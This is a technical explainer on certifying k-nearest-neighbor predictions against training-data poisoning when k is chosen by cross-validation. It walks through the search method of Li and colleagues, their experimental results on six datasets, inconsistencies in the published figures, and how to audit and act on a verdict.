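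The full table of distances takes a lot of memory because it grows with the square of the number of points. For MNIST it would have 3.6 billion entries. When the largest candidate k is 6,000 and n is 180, a certifier needs only the nearest 6,180 neighbors of each held-out point, so it can store about 371 million entries instead.

Leave-one-out cross-validation allows another shortcut. *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression* (2024) deals with regression, where the prediction is the average of the neighbors' values. Each training point is its own nearest neighbor, so its k + 1 nearest points are itself and the k neighbors it would have if left out. The left-out prediction is therefore

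((k + 1) / k) × (average over the k + 1 nearest points) − (the point's own value) / k.

One fit with k + 1 neighbors gives the result for every left-out point. The formula also works for votes between two labels if one is coded as 1 and the other as 0. In the twelve-point example, A is 1 and B is 0. With k = 3, the four points nearest to the point at 101.1, including itself, are three A's and a B, so their average is 3/4. The formula gives (4/3) × (3/4) − 1/3 = 2/3, so A has two of the three votes.

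For each candidate k and each fold, Li and colleagues' program stores the set of held-out points misclassified with that k. At one bit per held-out point and candidate k, this record takes only 45 megabytes for MNIST.

When the program removes a set R, the stored errors can change in three ways:

- A misclassified point is in R. It is no longer a test case, so the program deletes it from the error set.
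- A remaining point was wrong before and is right now, because it has lost neighbors with other labels. The program deletes it from the error set.
- A remaining point was right before and is wrong now, because it has lost neighbors with its own label. The program adds it to the error set.

The program then divides the number of errors in each fold by the fold's new size, averages over the folds, and selects the k with the smallest average.

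### Finding the held-out points that could change

The program still has to find out which remaining points changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It reclassifies a held-out point only if the point meets three conditions:

1. It isn't in R.
2. At least one point of R is among its nearest neighbors in the other folds, counting as many neighbors as the largest candidate k.
3. It fails the all-candidates test with budget n when the other folds serve as the training set.

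A point that fails the second condition keeps the same voters at every candidate k. If it fails the third, its voters may change, but no removal within the budget can change its predicted label at any candidate k. In either case, its stored results are still correct.

*Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (2021) uses a version of the second condition to speed up a method that attaches confidence levels to predictions. It stores a score for each training point and updates that score only if the new point is among the training point's k nearest neighbors.

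The second condition excludes fewer points when the largest candidate or the removal set is large. With MNIST and candidates up to 6,000, each training point is on average among the 6,000 nearest neighbors of 6,000 held-out points, or a tenth of the dataset. Removing one point therefore leaves about nine tenths of the held-out points with the same voters. But if the program removes 180 random points, almost every held-out point loses at least one of its 6,000 nearest neighbors.

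Most of the exclusions then have to come from the third condition, which rules out points that lie deep in a region with a single label. This condition doesn't depend on R, so the program can test each held-out point once and use the result for every removal set on the list.

The program could also apply the second condition to each candidate k separately. At k = 1, for example, a held-out point needs a new check only if its nearest neighbor is in R, no matter how many of its more distant neighbors are in R.

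### Removing the point at 102, step by step

In the twelve-point example, each fold holds one point, the largest candidate is 3, and n is 1. The first round of cross-validation stores these error sets:

- for k = 1: −50, −49.2, 1, 101.1, 102 and 102.8
- for k = 3: −51.1, −50, −49.2, 1 and 102

Next, the search removes the B at 102. This point is in both error sets, so the program deletes it from both. Its fold is now empty and no longer counts toward the average.

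The program next finds the four held-out points with 102 among their three nearest neighbors, which are 100, 101.1, 102.8 and 104. All four fail the all-candidates test, so the program reclassifies them. The points 101.1 and 102.8 fail because k = 1 gives B and k = 3 gives A. For 100 and 104, both values of k give A, but at k = 1 a single removal could make the B at 102 the nearest neighbor.

The nearest neighbor of 101.1 is now the A at 100, and the nearest neighbor of 102.8 is the A at 104. Both points were misclassified for k = 1 and are now classified correctly, so the program deletes them from the error set for k = 1. The points at 100 and 104 were classified correctly for both values of k and still are. The other seven points keep their stored results, so the program makes eight new classifications instead of 22.

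No point goes from right to wrong in this case, but removing the B at −50 produces all three kinds of change. The removed point was itself an error for both values of k. The B at −51.1 now has the A at −49.2 as its nearest neighbor, so k = 1 now gets it wrong. The A at −49.2 now has two A's among its three nearest neighbors instead of one, so k = 3 now gets it right. The table shows how the program updates the number of errors in each case.

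| | Remove 102, k = 1 | Remove 102, k = 3 | Remove −50, k = 1 | Remove −50, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored errors | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Removed point was an error | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong before, right now | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Right before, wrong now | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| **New error** | **3/11** | **4/11** | **6/11** | **3/11** |

Without −50, cross-validation still selects k = 3 and the label stays A, so the search continues. Without 102, cross-validation selects k = 1 and the label changes to B, so the program returns "falsified" with {102} as evidence.

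Some removals need no new classifications. The A at −3.1 is among the three nearest neighbors of −4.3, −2 and 1, but all three of those points pass the all-candidates test. The A itself isn't in either error set, so removing it leaves the error counts at six and five and reduces the number of test cases to eleven.

### When the search is exact

Without a time limit, the search is exact, like the plain enumeration, and always ends with certified or falsified. A falsified verdict is correct because the program has found a dataset in Δₙ(T) that gives a different label. Certification at step 6 is correct because the list contains every possible counterexample and the program has tried them all.

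This requires the folds, the list of candidate values and the tie rules to be the same for every removal set. The tie rules also affect the pruning. In the earlier star-and-triangle example with k = 2, the smallest removal that flips the label is one point if triangle wins ties and two if star does. With n = 1, a program that breaks ties in favor of star would list no sets for k = 2. If the deployed system breaks ties in favor of triangle, removing one star changes the label at this k, and the program could miss a counterexample.

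A certificate from the search is narrower than one from the all-candidates test because it covers only the folds that the search used. A falsified verdict also depends on the folds if the removal set changes the prediction by changing k, because cross-validation may select a different k if the data are divided differently.

Under a time limit, the procedure may also return "unknown." Li and colleagues allowed their program 30 minutes per input, and at n = 3, one of the 15 Iris inputs was still undecided.

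### Why large budgets favor falsification

With a budget in the hundreds, the list is usually far too long to finish. Suppose that n = 180 on MNIST and that k = 5 is the only candidate whose minimum is within the budget. The pruning works best if this minimum is 180, because all 180 removals must then come from the 185 nearest points. That still leaves C(185, 180), or about 1.7 billion sets. At a thousand sets per second, the search would take 20 days. If the minimum is 179, one of the removals may come from anywhere in the dataset. The number of sets then rises to about 3 × 10¹⁵, which would take about 97,000 years to search.

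Large values of k weaken the pruning further. At k = 6,000, the group of nearby points has 6,180 members, about a tenth of the dataset. A random set of 180 points contains 18 or 19 of these members on average. If the minimum at this k is 10, the rule excludes only about 1% of the sets of size 180.

The search can finish if every minimum within the budget is close to n and belongs to a small k. At k = 1, for instance, a minimum of 180 leaves only 181 sets. But Li and colleagues report that for MNIST at n = 180, all certified predictions passed the all-candidates test, and none came from working through the list.

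One counterexample is enough for a falsified verdict, so the program may find one early even if the list of removal sets is extremely long. How soon it finds one depends heavily on the order in which it tries the sets, which the published pseudocode doesn't specify.

Researchers face a similar problem with other learning methods. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) defines it as finding the group of training points, up to a given size, whose removal most changes a chosen quantity, such as a prediction. Most approaches are greedy heuristics, which use simple rules to build an approximately best group instead of comparing all groups. Such a heuristic can prove that a prediction is fragile by finding a group whose removal changes it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the prediction is robust.

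For nearest neighbors, a natural greedy choice is Su and colleagues' procedure, which removes the nearest points labeled y. At a fixed k, it finds the smallest removal that flips the prediction. Removing more points labeled y can't change the prediction back to y, because no such removal gives y more votes or takes a vote from another label.

A quick test for fragile predictions follows from the definitions, though it isn't part of the 2023 procedure. If the minimum flipping removal is at most n for every candidate k, then removing the n nearest points labeled y, or all of them if there are fewer, makes every candidate k give a label other than y. The prediction then changes whichever k cross-validation selects, so the program has a counterexample to robustness without running cross-validation. The program only needs to check the values of k on the shortlist.

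The eleven labels A A B A A A A B B B B illustrate how the two quick tests handle different cases. For k = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the smallest number of removals that flips the prediction is 2, 5, 4, 3 and 2, respectively.

| Budget | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certified | Below the minimum at every k |
| 2, 3 or 4 | Depends on cross-validation | Enough to change the label at some values of k but not at others |
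| 5 or more | Falsified | Enough to change the label at every k |

With a budget of five removals, removing the five nearest A's leaves nearest points labeled B, A, B, B, B, B, and B wins at all five values of k.

Between these limits, the program has to find a removal set that changes the label at some k and makes cross-validation select that k. A sensible first attempt is to remove just enough nearby points labeled y to change the label at the k selected on T. If cross-validation still selects that k, the search is over. If it selects another k at which the prediction is still y, the program can use the rest of the budget to remove more points labeled y, or distant points whose removal makes the original k look more accurate. When these attempts fail and n is large, the program will almost certainly reach its time limit and return unknown, even if the prediction is robust.

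## What the experiments show about speed and certified rates

Li and colleagues measured the shortlist method in 2022 and the full search procedure in 2023. The 2023 paper compares the two on six datasets and also runs plain enumeration and the vote-gap certificate of Jia and colleagues.

### Six datasets with randomly altered points

| Dataset | Contents | Training points | Test inputs | Labels | Features |
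|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Flower measurements | 135 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Digits | Handwritten digits | 1,617 | 180 | 10 | 64 |
| HAR | Smartphone sensor data on human activity | 9,784 | 515 | 6 | 561 |
| Letter | Letters of the alphabet | 18,999 | 1,000 | 26 | 16 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 36 |
| CIFAR10 | Small color photographs | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 288 |

Li and colleagues chose k by 10-fold cross-validation, with candidate values from 1 to a tenth of the training set's size. They wrote all four methods in Python with scikit-learn 0.24.2 and ran them on a single thread of a server with a 3 GHz AMD processor and 128 GB of memory. The time limit per test input was two hours for enumeration and 30 minutes for the other methods.

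The planted points were copies of existing points with random changes to their features and labels. A skilled attacker would do better. Placing points near particular inputs can leave the predictions for those inputs decided by only a few votes, which makes them harder to certify. Random changes seldom do this, so the certified shares describe data that are close to clean. The certificates are valid in either case, because each one covers every removal set, whatever the planted points look like.

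The paper doesn't report how many predictions the planted points changed. A falsified verdict in these experiments means that removing some set of at most n points changes the label, and most of those points were probably genuine.

### The verdicts at the largest budgets

The table gives the results of the 2023 procedure at the largest budget for each dataset.

| Dataset | n | Certified | Falsified | Unknown | Average time per input |
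|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 120 s |
| Digits | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19 s |
| HAR | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 21 s |
| Letter | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4 s |
| MNIST | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 47 s |
| CIFAR10 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 558 s |

The procedure decided at least 98% of the inputs on every dataset except Iris, where it left one of the 15 inputs (6.7%) undecided. The share of inputs it certified ranged from 86.7% on Iris to 5.6% on Letter.

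These shares include certified predictions whether or not their labels are correct, so they can't be compared with the certified accuracy that Jia and colleagues report, which includes only correct predictions.

### Where the time goes

The average times depend heavily on the few inputs that reached the 30-minute limit. On Iris, one of the 15 inputs ran for the full 1,800 seconds, which adds 120 seconds to the average. The other 14 must have taken almost no time. On MNIST, the 2.0% of inputs that timed out account for 36 seconds of the 47-second average.

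If certified inputs took a second or less, subtracting the timeouts leaves roughly 4 seconds per falsification on Letter, 26 on HAR and a little under 50 on MNIST. CIFAR10 had no timeouts, so its falsified inputs must have taken about 870 seconds each. CIFAR10 has eight times as many features as MNIST, which makes each distance slower to compute, but the paper doesn't explain the difference in running time. At 558 seconds per input, running all 10,000 CIFAR10 test inputs on a single thread would take 65 days.

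The average times can't include a separate first round of cross-validation for each input. Li and colleagues write that selecting k on MNIST may take 30 minutes. A quarter of the MNIST inputs failed the all-candidates test and needed that round, so repeating it for each of them would alone have raised the average to about 450 seconds. The program presumably ran the round once and reused the result. Someone checking a single MNIST prediction still has to wait for the first round, unless the prediction passes the all-candidates test.

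The 2023 tables list one second per input for the shortlist method on every dataset. Li and colleagues' slides for their 2022 paper list 16 minutes for MNIST and 25 minutes for CIFAR10. These figures are compatible if the minutes are for the whole test set, since 16 minutes over 10,000 inputs is about a tenth of a second each.

On MNIST with a budget of n = 1, the procedure certified 90% of the inputs, falsified none and left 10% unknown. With n = 180, it certified 75%, falsified 23% and left 2% unknown. The larger budget leaves fewer predictions robust but makes counterexamples much easier to find.

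The 10% at n = 1 also implies an upper bound on the search's speed. There are only about 60,000 ways to remove one point, and the program ran out of time before trying all those on its list, so it tried fewer than 34 removal sets per second. A somewhat longer time limit could have settled these inputs.

### The comparison with enumeration

Enumeration gives the true answer when it finishes, so Li and colleagues used it to check the other methods on the two smallest datasets. Each entry in the next table lists the numbers of inputs certified, falsified and left unknown, in that order.

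| Test | Enumeration | 2022 method | 2023 method | Time, enumeration | Time, 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, n = 1 | 15, 0, 0 | 14, 0, 1 | 15, 0, 0 | 49 s | 1 s |
| Iris, n = 2 | 14, 1, 0 | 13, 0, 2 | 14, 1, 0 | 3,086 s | 5 s |
| Iris, n = 3 | 0, 1, 14 | 11, 0, 4 | 13, 1, 1 | 6,721 s | 120 s |
| Digits, n = 1 | 0, 1, 179 | 172, 0, 8 | 179, 1, 0 | 7,168 s | 3 s |

On Iris with n = 2, the 2023 method was about 600 times as fast as enumeration and gave the same verdicts. On Digits it was more than 2,000 times as fast and decided all 180 inputs, while enumeration decided one.

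The paper describes the 2023 method as being as accurate as the ground truth, but enumeration finished on every input only for Iris with n = 1 and n = 2. Those two settings give 30 decisions, two for each of the same 15 flowers, and only one is a non-robust prediction. The agreement is a useful check that the program works as intended, but it provides little evidence about how often the search would miss a non-robust prediction on a larger dataset.

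Enumeration was too slow to finish at n = 3. It took about 0.36 seconds per removal set at n = 1, and at that rate the 410,175 sets at n = 3 would have taken about 41 hours per input.

The 2023 Digits runs probably came close to finishing. According to the 2022 slides, enumeration took 8,032 seconds on Digits with n = 1, about 14 minutes more than the 2023 limit of 7,200 seconds. At the same speed, each 2023 run would have tried about 90% of the removal sets before it stopped.

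The slides give the 2022 method's accuracy on Digits as 96.1%, or 173 of 180 inputs. This matches the table if accuracy counts both the 172 inputs the method certified and the one it did not certify that the 2023 method falsified, since that prediction is non-robust. The same reading explains the 93.3% for Iris with n = 2, where 13 certified inputs and one non-robust input make 14 of 15. If this reading is right, Li and colleagues had complete ground truth for Digits in 2022, and it agrees with the 2023 verdicts of 179 robust predictions and one non-robust prediction.

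### What the search added to the 2022 method

Li and colleagues call the 2023 method "significantly more accurate" than the two earlier ones. Their example is CIFAR10, where the 2023 method resolved 100% of the inputs and the 2022 method resolved 36.0%. Comparing only the certified shares gives a different impression.

| Dataset | n | Certified, 2022 method | Certified, 2023 method | Falsified, 2023 method |
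|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 73.3% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| Digits | 16 | 80.6% | 80.0% | 19.0% |
| HAR | 97 | 71.7% | 71.8% | 26.8% |
| Letter | 190 | 5.5% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| MNIST | 180 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 150 | 36.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% |

On every dataset except Iris, nearly all the additional verdicts are falsifications. The 2023 method certified one more input than the 2022 method on HAR and one more on Letter. On Iris it certified two more, because with 135 points and n = 3 the search can sometimes finish its whole list.

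On Digits, the 2023 method certified one fewer input. This can happen when the all-candidates test fails on a prediction that the shortlist method can prove robust, because the 2023 method then relies on the search, which may run out of time. Running the shortlist method between the all-candidates test and the search would certify such inputs and add little running time.

The 2022 method left 64.0% of the CIFAR10 inputs unknown, and its own results couldn't show whether loose bounds were the cause. The search later found a counterexample for 64.0% of the inputs, so the 2022 method had already certified every robust prediction, at least to the precision reported. On MNIST, the search falsified 23.0% of the predictions, so at most 77.0% can be robust. Both methods certified 75.0%, which is at least 97% of the robust predictions.

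The fast tests miss very few robust predictions in practice at these budgets, although it is easy to construct ones that they miss. On MNIST with n = 180, all the certificates came from the all-candidates test. On the larger datasets, the search adds almost no certificates, but it shows that the remaining predictions, which would otherwise be unknown, are fragile, and it provides a removal set as evidence.

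### Why almost every Letter prediction was fragile

Letter stands out, with 94.4% of its predictions falsified, probably because Li and colleagues set the budget n as a percentage of the whole training set. With 26 classes, 1% of the data is a much larger share of each class.

| Dataset | n | Average points per label | n as a share of these | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 45 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
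| Digits | 16 | 162 | 9.9% | 19.0% |
| HAR | 97 | 1,631 | 5.9% | 26.8% |
| Letter | 190 | 731 | 26.0% | 94.4% |
| MNIST | 180 | 6,000 | 3.0% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 150 | 5,000 | 3.0% | 64.0% |

The most effective removals usually take away nearby points with the predicted label. With n = 190, they can take away the 190 examples of a letter that are closest to the input, about a quarter of the roughly 731 examples of that letter. Few predictions will stay the same after that.

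The very large candidate values of k, such as 1,899, are a less likely cause. They can easily make a prediction fail the all-candidates test, but a falsification requires cross-validation to select the k at which the label changes, and such large values should be too inaccurate to be selected.

The size of n relative to a class doesn't explain all the differences between datasets. It is 3.0% for both MNIST and CIFAR10, yet CIFAR10 had almost three times as many falsified predictions. CIFAR10's photographs are much harder to tell apart than handwritten digits, so an input is more likely to have neighbors with other labels. HAR also had more falsifications than Digits, even though its n was smaller relative to a class.

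Rerunning Letter with n = 22, which is 3% of the examples for an average letter, would test this explanation. If most predictions were still fragile, something other than the budget would have to be the cause.

### A doubt about the candidate values

The certified share for CIFAR10 is hard to reconcile with the candidate values the paper describes. If k = 1 is a candidate, a prediction can pass the all-candidates test only when the n + 1 training points nearest the test input all have the same label. Otherwise, at most n of those points have the predicted label, and an attacker could remove them so that the nearest remaining point has a different label.

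For MNIST with n = 180, this means that 75.0% of the test digits have 181 nearest neighbors showing the same digit. That is a strict condition, but handwritten digits do form fairly clean clusters. For CIFAR10 with n = 150, it means that 36.0% of the test photographs have 151 nearest neighbors of the same kind. It would be surprising if even a few percent did, because CIFAR10 includes cats, dogs, deer and horses, which overlap heavily when a few hundred numbers summarize each picture.

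The 2022 method has no search and certified the same 36.0%, so the search can't account for the difference. Its shortlist would almost certainly have kept k = 1, because its error bounds can seldom rule that value out.

A candidate list without the smallest values of k would explain the figure. If the list started in the hundreds, for instance, a prediction could pass certification with a comfortable majority of neighbors rather than all of them. A user who starts the list at 1 should therefore expect a lower certified share on data like CIFAR10.

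Anyone with the same features could check this without running the search or cross-validation, by finding the 151 nearest neighbors of each test input and counting how often they all have the same label.

### Why the comparison with Jia and colleagues is uneven

At the largest budgets, Jia and colleagues' certificate covered 61.9% of the inputs in MNIST, 10.0% in CIFAR10 and none in the other four datasets. Li and colleagues present this as low accuracy, but the two groups were proving different things.

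Jia and colleagues also cover removals and replacements. Gao and colleagues proved that, for a fixed k, the smallest number of replaced points that changes a correct prediction is exactly half the vote margin, rounded up. Removals are a much weaker attack than replacements, so a method that considers only removals will certify more predictions than one that considers both, even if each method is perfect. When Jia and colleagues' certificate returns "unknown", the prediction may therefore actually be vulnerable to an attack that the 2023 experiments don't consider.

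Their certificate covers less in another respect, because it assumes a fixed k. The 61.9% result on MNIST therefore doesn't prove robustness for a system that tunes k on poisoned data, although the 2023 tables list it as certified.

The results also depend on the values of k used for certification, which the paper doesn't give. The vote-gap formula can't certify anything when k is below 2n, so the certificates required a k of at least 360 on MNIST and at least 300 on CIFAR10. Cross-validation rarely chooses such a large k on MNIST, where a small k tends to be most accurate. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 on both datasets, and the comparison may have used the same value.

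On Iris with n = 1, the method certified none of the 15 inputs, although enumeration showed that all of them were robust to removals. With k = 3, any input whose three neighbors agreed would have been certified, so the lack of certificates suggests that k was 1 or 2. Any k below 32 on Digits (n = 16), 194 on HAR (n = 97) or 380 on Letter (n = 190) would also have guaranteed a certified rate of zero.

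A more informative comparison would use the same fixed k for the removal test. Both methods would then be tested against the same attack, and any further difference from the 2023 method would come from accounting for the choice of k.

### Inconsistencies in the published figures

The published version of the 2023 paper contains several small errors and puzzles:

- The text gives the 2022 method 11 certified inputs of 15 on Iris with n = 2, but the table gives 13. The figure of 11 belongs to n = 3, so the table is probably right.
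- The text discusses the MNIST results with reference to a figure that doesn't exist. The percentages evidently refer to the MNIST panel of the last figure.
- The three shares for HAR add up to 99.4%. The missing 0.6% corresponds to three of the 515 inputs.
- The paper prints the certified share for Iris as 86.6%, although 13 of 15 rounds to 86.7%.
- The text says that enumeration can finish on both small datasets, but it left 179 of the 180 Digits inputs undecided.

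Li and colleagues' final conference version still has the wrong count for Iris and the reference to the missing figure. None of these errors changes the overall findings.

The 2022 slides list Letter with 10 classes and 36 features, while the 2023 paper lists 26 classes and 16 features. The slides give the same numbers for MNIST, so this looks like a copying mistake. With 10 classes, the budget in the calculation above would be only 10% of an average class.

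Nearly all the percentages for MNIST and CIFAR10 are whole numbers, which is also odd. With 10,000 test inputs each, one would expect more figures like the 38.1% that Jia and colleagues' method left unknown on MNIST. Li and colleagues may have rounded the percentages. The 19.0% and 1.0% reported for Digits can't be exact, since 34 and 2 inputs out of 180 are 18.9% and 1.1%. They may instead have run the slower methods on a sample, which would also avoid 65 days of computing for CIFAR10. If the sample had 100 inputs, the 36.0% certified on CIFAR10 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

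### Code and replication

The 2023 paper describes a software tool but doesn't link to it. The home page of the first author, Yannan Li, lists both papers without code. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or a later evaluation of the full procedure. The closest follow-up is the same team's work on fairness, which covers mislabeled data and uses different datasets.

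The paper leaves out details needed for an exact replication, including the fold assignments, the tie-breaking rules, the order in which the search tries removal sets, the random seed for the planted points, and the values of k given to Jia and colleagues' certificate.

The certified shares are much easier to check than the falsified ones, because the all-candidates test needs neither the folds nor the search. Running the test twice, once with the list starting at 1 and once without the small values, would show which list gives 75.0% on MNIST and 36.0% on CIFAR10.

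## Acting on a verdict and auditing a reported one

Li and colleagues suggest using a prediction if the checker certifies it and discarding it if the checker falsifies it. They give no rule for unknown verdicts. Whether this policy suits a user depends on how harmful a wrong label is compared with no label, and on how much each verdict establishes.

### Using a certified label

A certified label is as reliable as one from a classifier trained on clean data, as long as the attacker planted at most n points and changed nothing else. If the clean classifier gets one in ten certified inputs wrong, certification won't correct those errors.

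The guarantee covers the winning label but not its share of the votes. In the earlier example, the eleven nearest neighbors have labels A A B A A A A B B B B and k is fixed at 5, so A has four of the five votes. Three removals can reduce this to three of five, and A still wins. But consider a system that acts automatically only when the winning label has at least 70% of the votes. With the data as received, it would act, although it might not have acted with the clean data. The removal test can cover this decision too if it deletes n points labeled A from the k + n nearest and checks whether A still has at least 70% of the k votes. In this example, the decision to act is safe for up to two removals, and the label for up to three.

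A certificate applies to one version of T. If new rows arrive, the user has to run the check again. Deleting rows is easier to handle. Suppose a prediction is robust for a budget of n and a contributor later withdraws r points. The prediction on the smaller dataset is then robust for n − r, because removing n − r more points takes at most n from the original T. (If the certificate depends on the folds, the remaining points must keep theirs.)

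### Responding to a falsified or unknown verdict

A falsified verdict shows that the label depends on n or fewer training points. Clean datasets also produce many such predictions. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* gives an example from a standard, unpoisoned set of handwritten digits, in which relabeling two training examples is enough for a linear classifier to label a 0 as a 4. The label that appears after a removal is no better, because deleting enough genuine A's near an input removes the evidence for A and makes B win.

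An inspector can start with the removal set. With k fixed at 5 and n = 4, removing any four of the six A's above changes the label to B. If the inspector can confirm that three of the six are clean, no removal of other points can change the label at this k, because those three A's always come before the third B. Confirming the points in one reported removal set isn't enough in general, since removing a different set may also change the label.

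An attacker can also exploit a policy of discarding falsified predictions. Suppose k is fixed at 3, n is 1, and the nearest clean points are A, A, B, A. The prediction is A, and no single removal changes it. The attacker then plants a B at the same position as the input, making the order B, A, A, B, A. The prediction is still A, but removing either of the two nearest As would now change it to B, so the checker returns falsified. The user then discards a correct label that the planted point didn't change. A system that discards falsified predictions therefore needs a fallback, such as a human decision or a classifier trained on a small trusted dataset.

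An unknown verdict isn't evidence for or against robustness. The user can allow more time or try the shortlist method, but should treat the prediction as uncertified until the verdict is resolved. In a report on many inputs, unknown verdicts mean that the robust share is known only within a range, which for Iris at n = 3 is 86.7% to 93.3%.

### Auditing a reported verdict

An auditor needs the training data, the input as the classifier received it, the budget, the candidate values, the fold numbers and the tie rules. A falsified verdict should come with its removal set, and a certified one with the name of the test that produced it. The audit then has five steps:

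1. Run the whole pipeline on T and confirm the reported label.
2. If the verdict is falsified, check that the removal set contains at most n rows and that all of them are in T. Delete them, run cross-validation from scratch, and confirm that the label changes.
3. Confirm that the remaining rows kept their folds and that the preprocessing matches what the report describes. Repeat step 2 with ties broken the other way.
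4. Compare the candidate values in the report with those in the deployed system.
5. If the verdict is certified, recompute the all-candidates test with separately written code.

On MNIST, the first two steps take about an hour, based on Li and colleagues' figure of 30 minutes per round of cross-validation. Rerunning from scratch also catches mistakes in the checker's incremental updates.

Step 3 separates strong counterexamples from weak ones. In the twelve-point example, removing the point 102 changes the label under any tie rule, while removing the point −49.2 changes it only if the system breaks ties in favor of the smaller k.

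Candidate lists are easy to mix up. Li and colleagues' paper gives 1 to 5,000 as an example of a reasonable range but uses 1 to a tenth of the dataset's size in its experiments. If the deployed list is a shortened version of the reported one, a certificate from the all-candidates test still holds, because the test passed at every value on the longer list. A certificate from the search may no longer hold. For example, with the twelve points and the input at −0.6, the prediction is robust to one removal when the candidates are 1 and 3. If the deployed system drops 3, removing the A at −2 makes the B at 1 the nearest neighbor and changes the label.

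The code for step 5 is short, and the auditor can try it first on cases with known answers:

| Case | Candidate values | n | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve points, input at 0 | 1, 3 | 1 | Fails: the labels differ |
| Twelve points, input at −0.6 | 1, 3 | 1 | Fails at k = 1 |
| Eleven neighbors | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | Passes |
| Eleven neighbors | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2 | Fails at k = 1 and k = 9 |
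| Eleven neighbors | 3, 5 | 3 | Passes |
| Eleven neighbors | 3, 5 | 4 | Fails at k = 5 |

A failure in step 5 doesn't refute a certificate that came from the search. To check such a certificate, the auditor has to repeat the search, which is realistic only for small datasets and budgets. If someone reports a search certificate for a budget in the hundreds, the auditor should ask how many removal sets the program tried.

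### Certified share and certified accuracy

Li and colleagues' certified share includes wrong predictions, while the certified accuracy that Jia and colleagues report does not. If a fraction a of the predictions are correct and a fraction c are certified, the fraction that are both lies between

max(0, a + c − 1) and min(a, c).

For example, if 95% of predictions are correct and 75% are certified, between 70% and 75% are both. If 50% are correct and 36% are certified, between 0% and 36% are both.

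A useless classifier can have a certified share of 100%. Suppose 900 training points are labeled "harmless" and 100 are labeled "fraud", and k is so large that "harmless" always wins. With a budget of 50, every prediction is certified, but the classifier never detects fraud.

### One attack on many inputs

If the checker certifies 7,500 predictions, all of them hold at the same time, because each certificate covers every removal set within the budget, including the set of exactly the planted points.

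Falsified verdicts don't combine in this way, because each input may need its own removal set. Suppose k is fixed, n is 180, and each of 100 falsified inputs needs ten removals from a different neighborhood. One removal set can then change at most 18 of the 100 labels. Likewise, Li and colleagues falsified 94.4% of Letter predictions, but a single attacker may not be able to change all of those labels at once. To measure what one removal set does, the user can delete it, choose k once, and relabel all the inputs.

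Jia and colleagues define certified accuracy as the lowest accuracy on the whole test set that any single poisoned dataset within the budget can cause. Counting the inputs that are certified one by one gives a lower bound on this figure, because it allows the attacker a different poisoned dataset for each input. Joint certification, their method for groups of inputs, can raise the bound.

### What to change when too few predictions are certified

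Lowering n does not reduce accuracy, because the classifier stays the same. But it needs a justification, such as better records of where the data came from. The gain may also be modest. On MNIST, lowering n from 180 to 1 raised the certified share only from 75% to 90%.

Shortening the list of candidate values can't make the all-candidates test harder to pass, and it makes the test easier to pass if the dropped values were the ones that failed. But accuracy falls if a dropped value was the best one. Li and colleagues don't report results for different lists, so users have to measure this loss on trusted data. It is likely to be larger when the dropped values are small, since Jia and colleagues found that a smaller k was more accurate without an attack.

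Fixing k in advance removes indirect influence. The removal test is then exact, so there are no unknown verdicts, and the folds no longer matter. With k fixed at 3 in the twelve-point example, the planted point at 102 is harmless, and the label stays A after any two removals. But if k is "fixed" by running cross-validation on T, the attacker has the same influence as before. The drawback of fixing k is the accuracy lost by not using the best k for the data.

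Collecting more trusted data for each class makes the same n a smaller threat. Suppose a new genuine point with the same label ranks right after each of the eleven neighbors above. With k = 5, the third B moves from ninth place to fifteenth, and the number of removals needed to change the label rises from four to ten. The extra data takes effort to collect but probably shouldn't reduce accuracy. Copying existing rows doesn't help, because removing a planted point would also mean removing its copies.

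The last option is to answer only when the prediction is certified. At the largest budgets in Li and colleagues' experiments, such a system would have answered three quarters of the MNIST inputs and about one in 18 of the Letter inputs. They don't report how accurate the certified predictions were.

### Certificates for other classifiers

Researchers have also developed certificates for other learning methods, and users should check whether these cover hyperparameter selection, as they would for k.

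*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2026) defines robustness as the smallest number of training labels that must be flipped for some linear classifier to fit every label in the changed training set and also give the test point the attacker's label. Computing this number is NP-complete, so the paper's tool computes a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, it splits the data into parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the results. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, trains a classifier and counts the original training points that this classifier gets wrong.

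The lower bound is weaker than it looks because the definition leaves out the training procedure, including any tuning. If the robustness is r, any linear classifier that predicts the attacker's label must disagree with at least r of the clean labels. After t flips, it still disagrees with at least r − t of the labels it was trained on. The bound therefore guarantees a prediction only if the trained classifier gets fewer than r − t training labels wrong, however its user tuned it. On census data with 80,136 training points, the average lower bound was about 87, so the classifier would have to fit about 99.9% of the labels.

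The upper bound doesn't prove that a prediction is fragile either. When the researchers flipped the labels their tool had found and retrained, the new model gave the test point the attacker's label in only 17% of cases on the pen-written digits and 33% on the census data.

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) certify models that learn by gradient descent, such as neural networks. Their method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every model parameter. At each training step, it bounds the updates that poisoning could cause and widens the limits accordingly. It certifies a prediction if the model gives the same label for all parameter values within the final limits. The budget of n poisoned points applies to each training batch, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker poisons n points in every batch.

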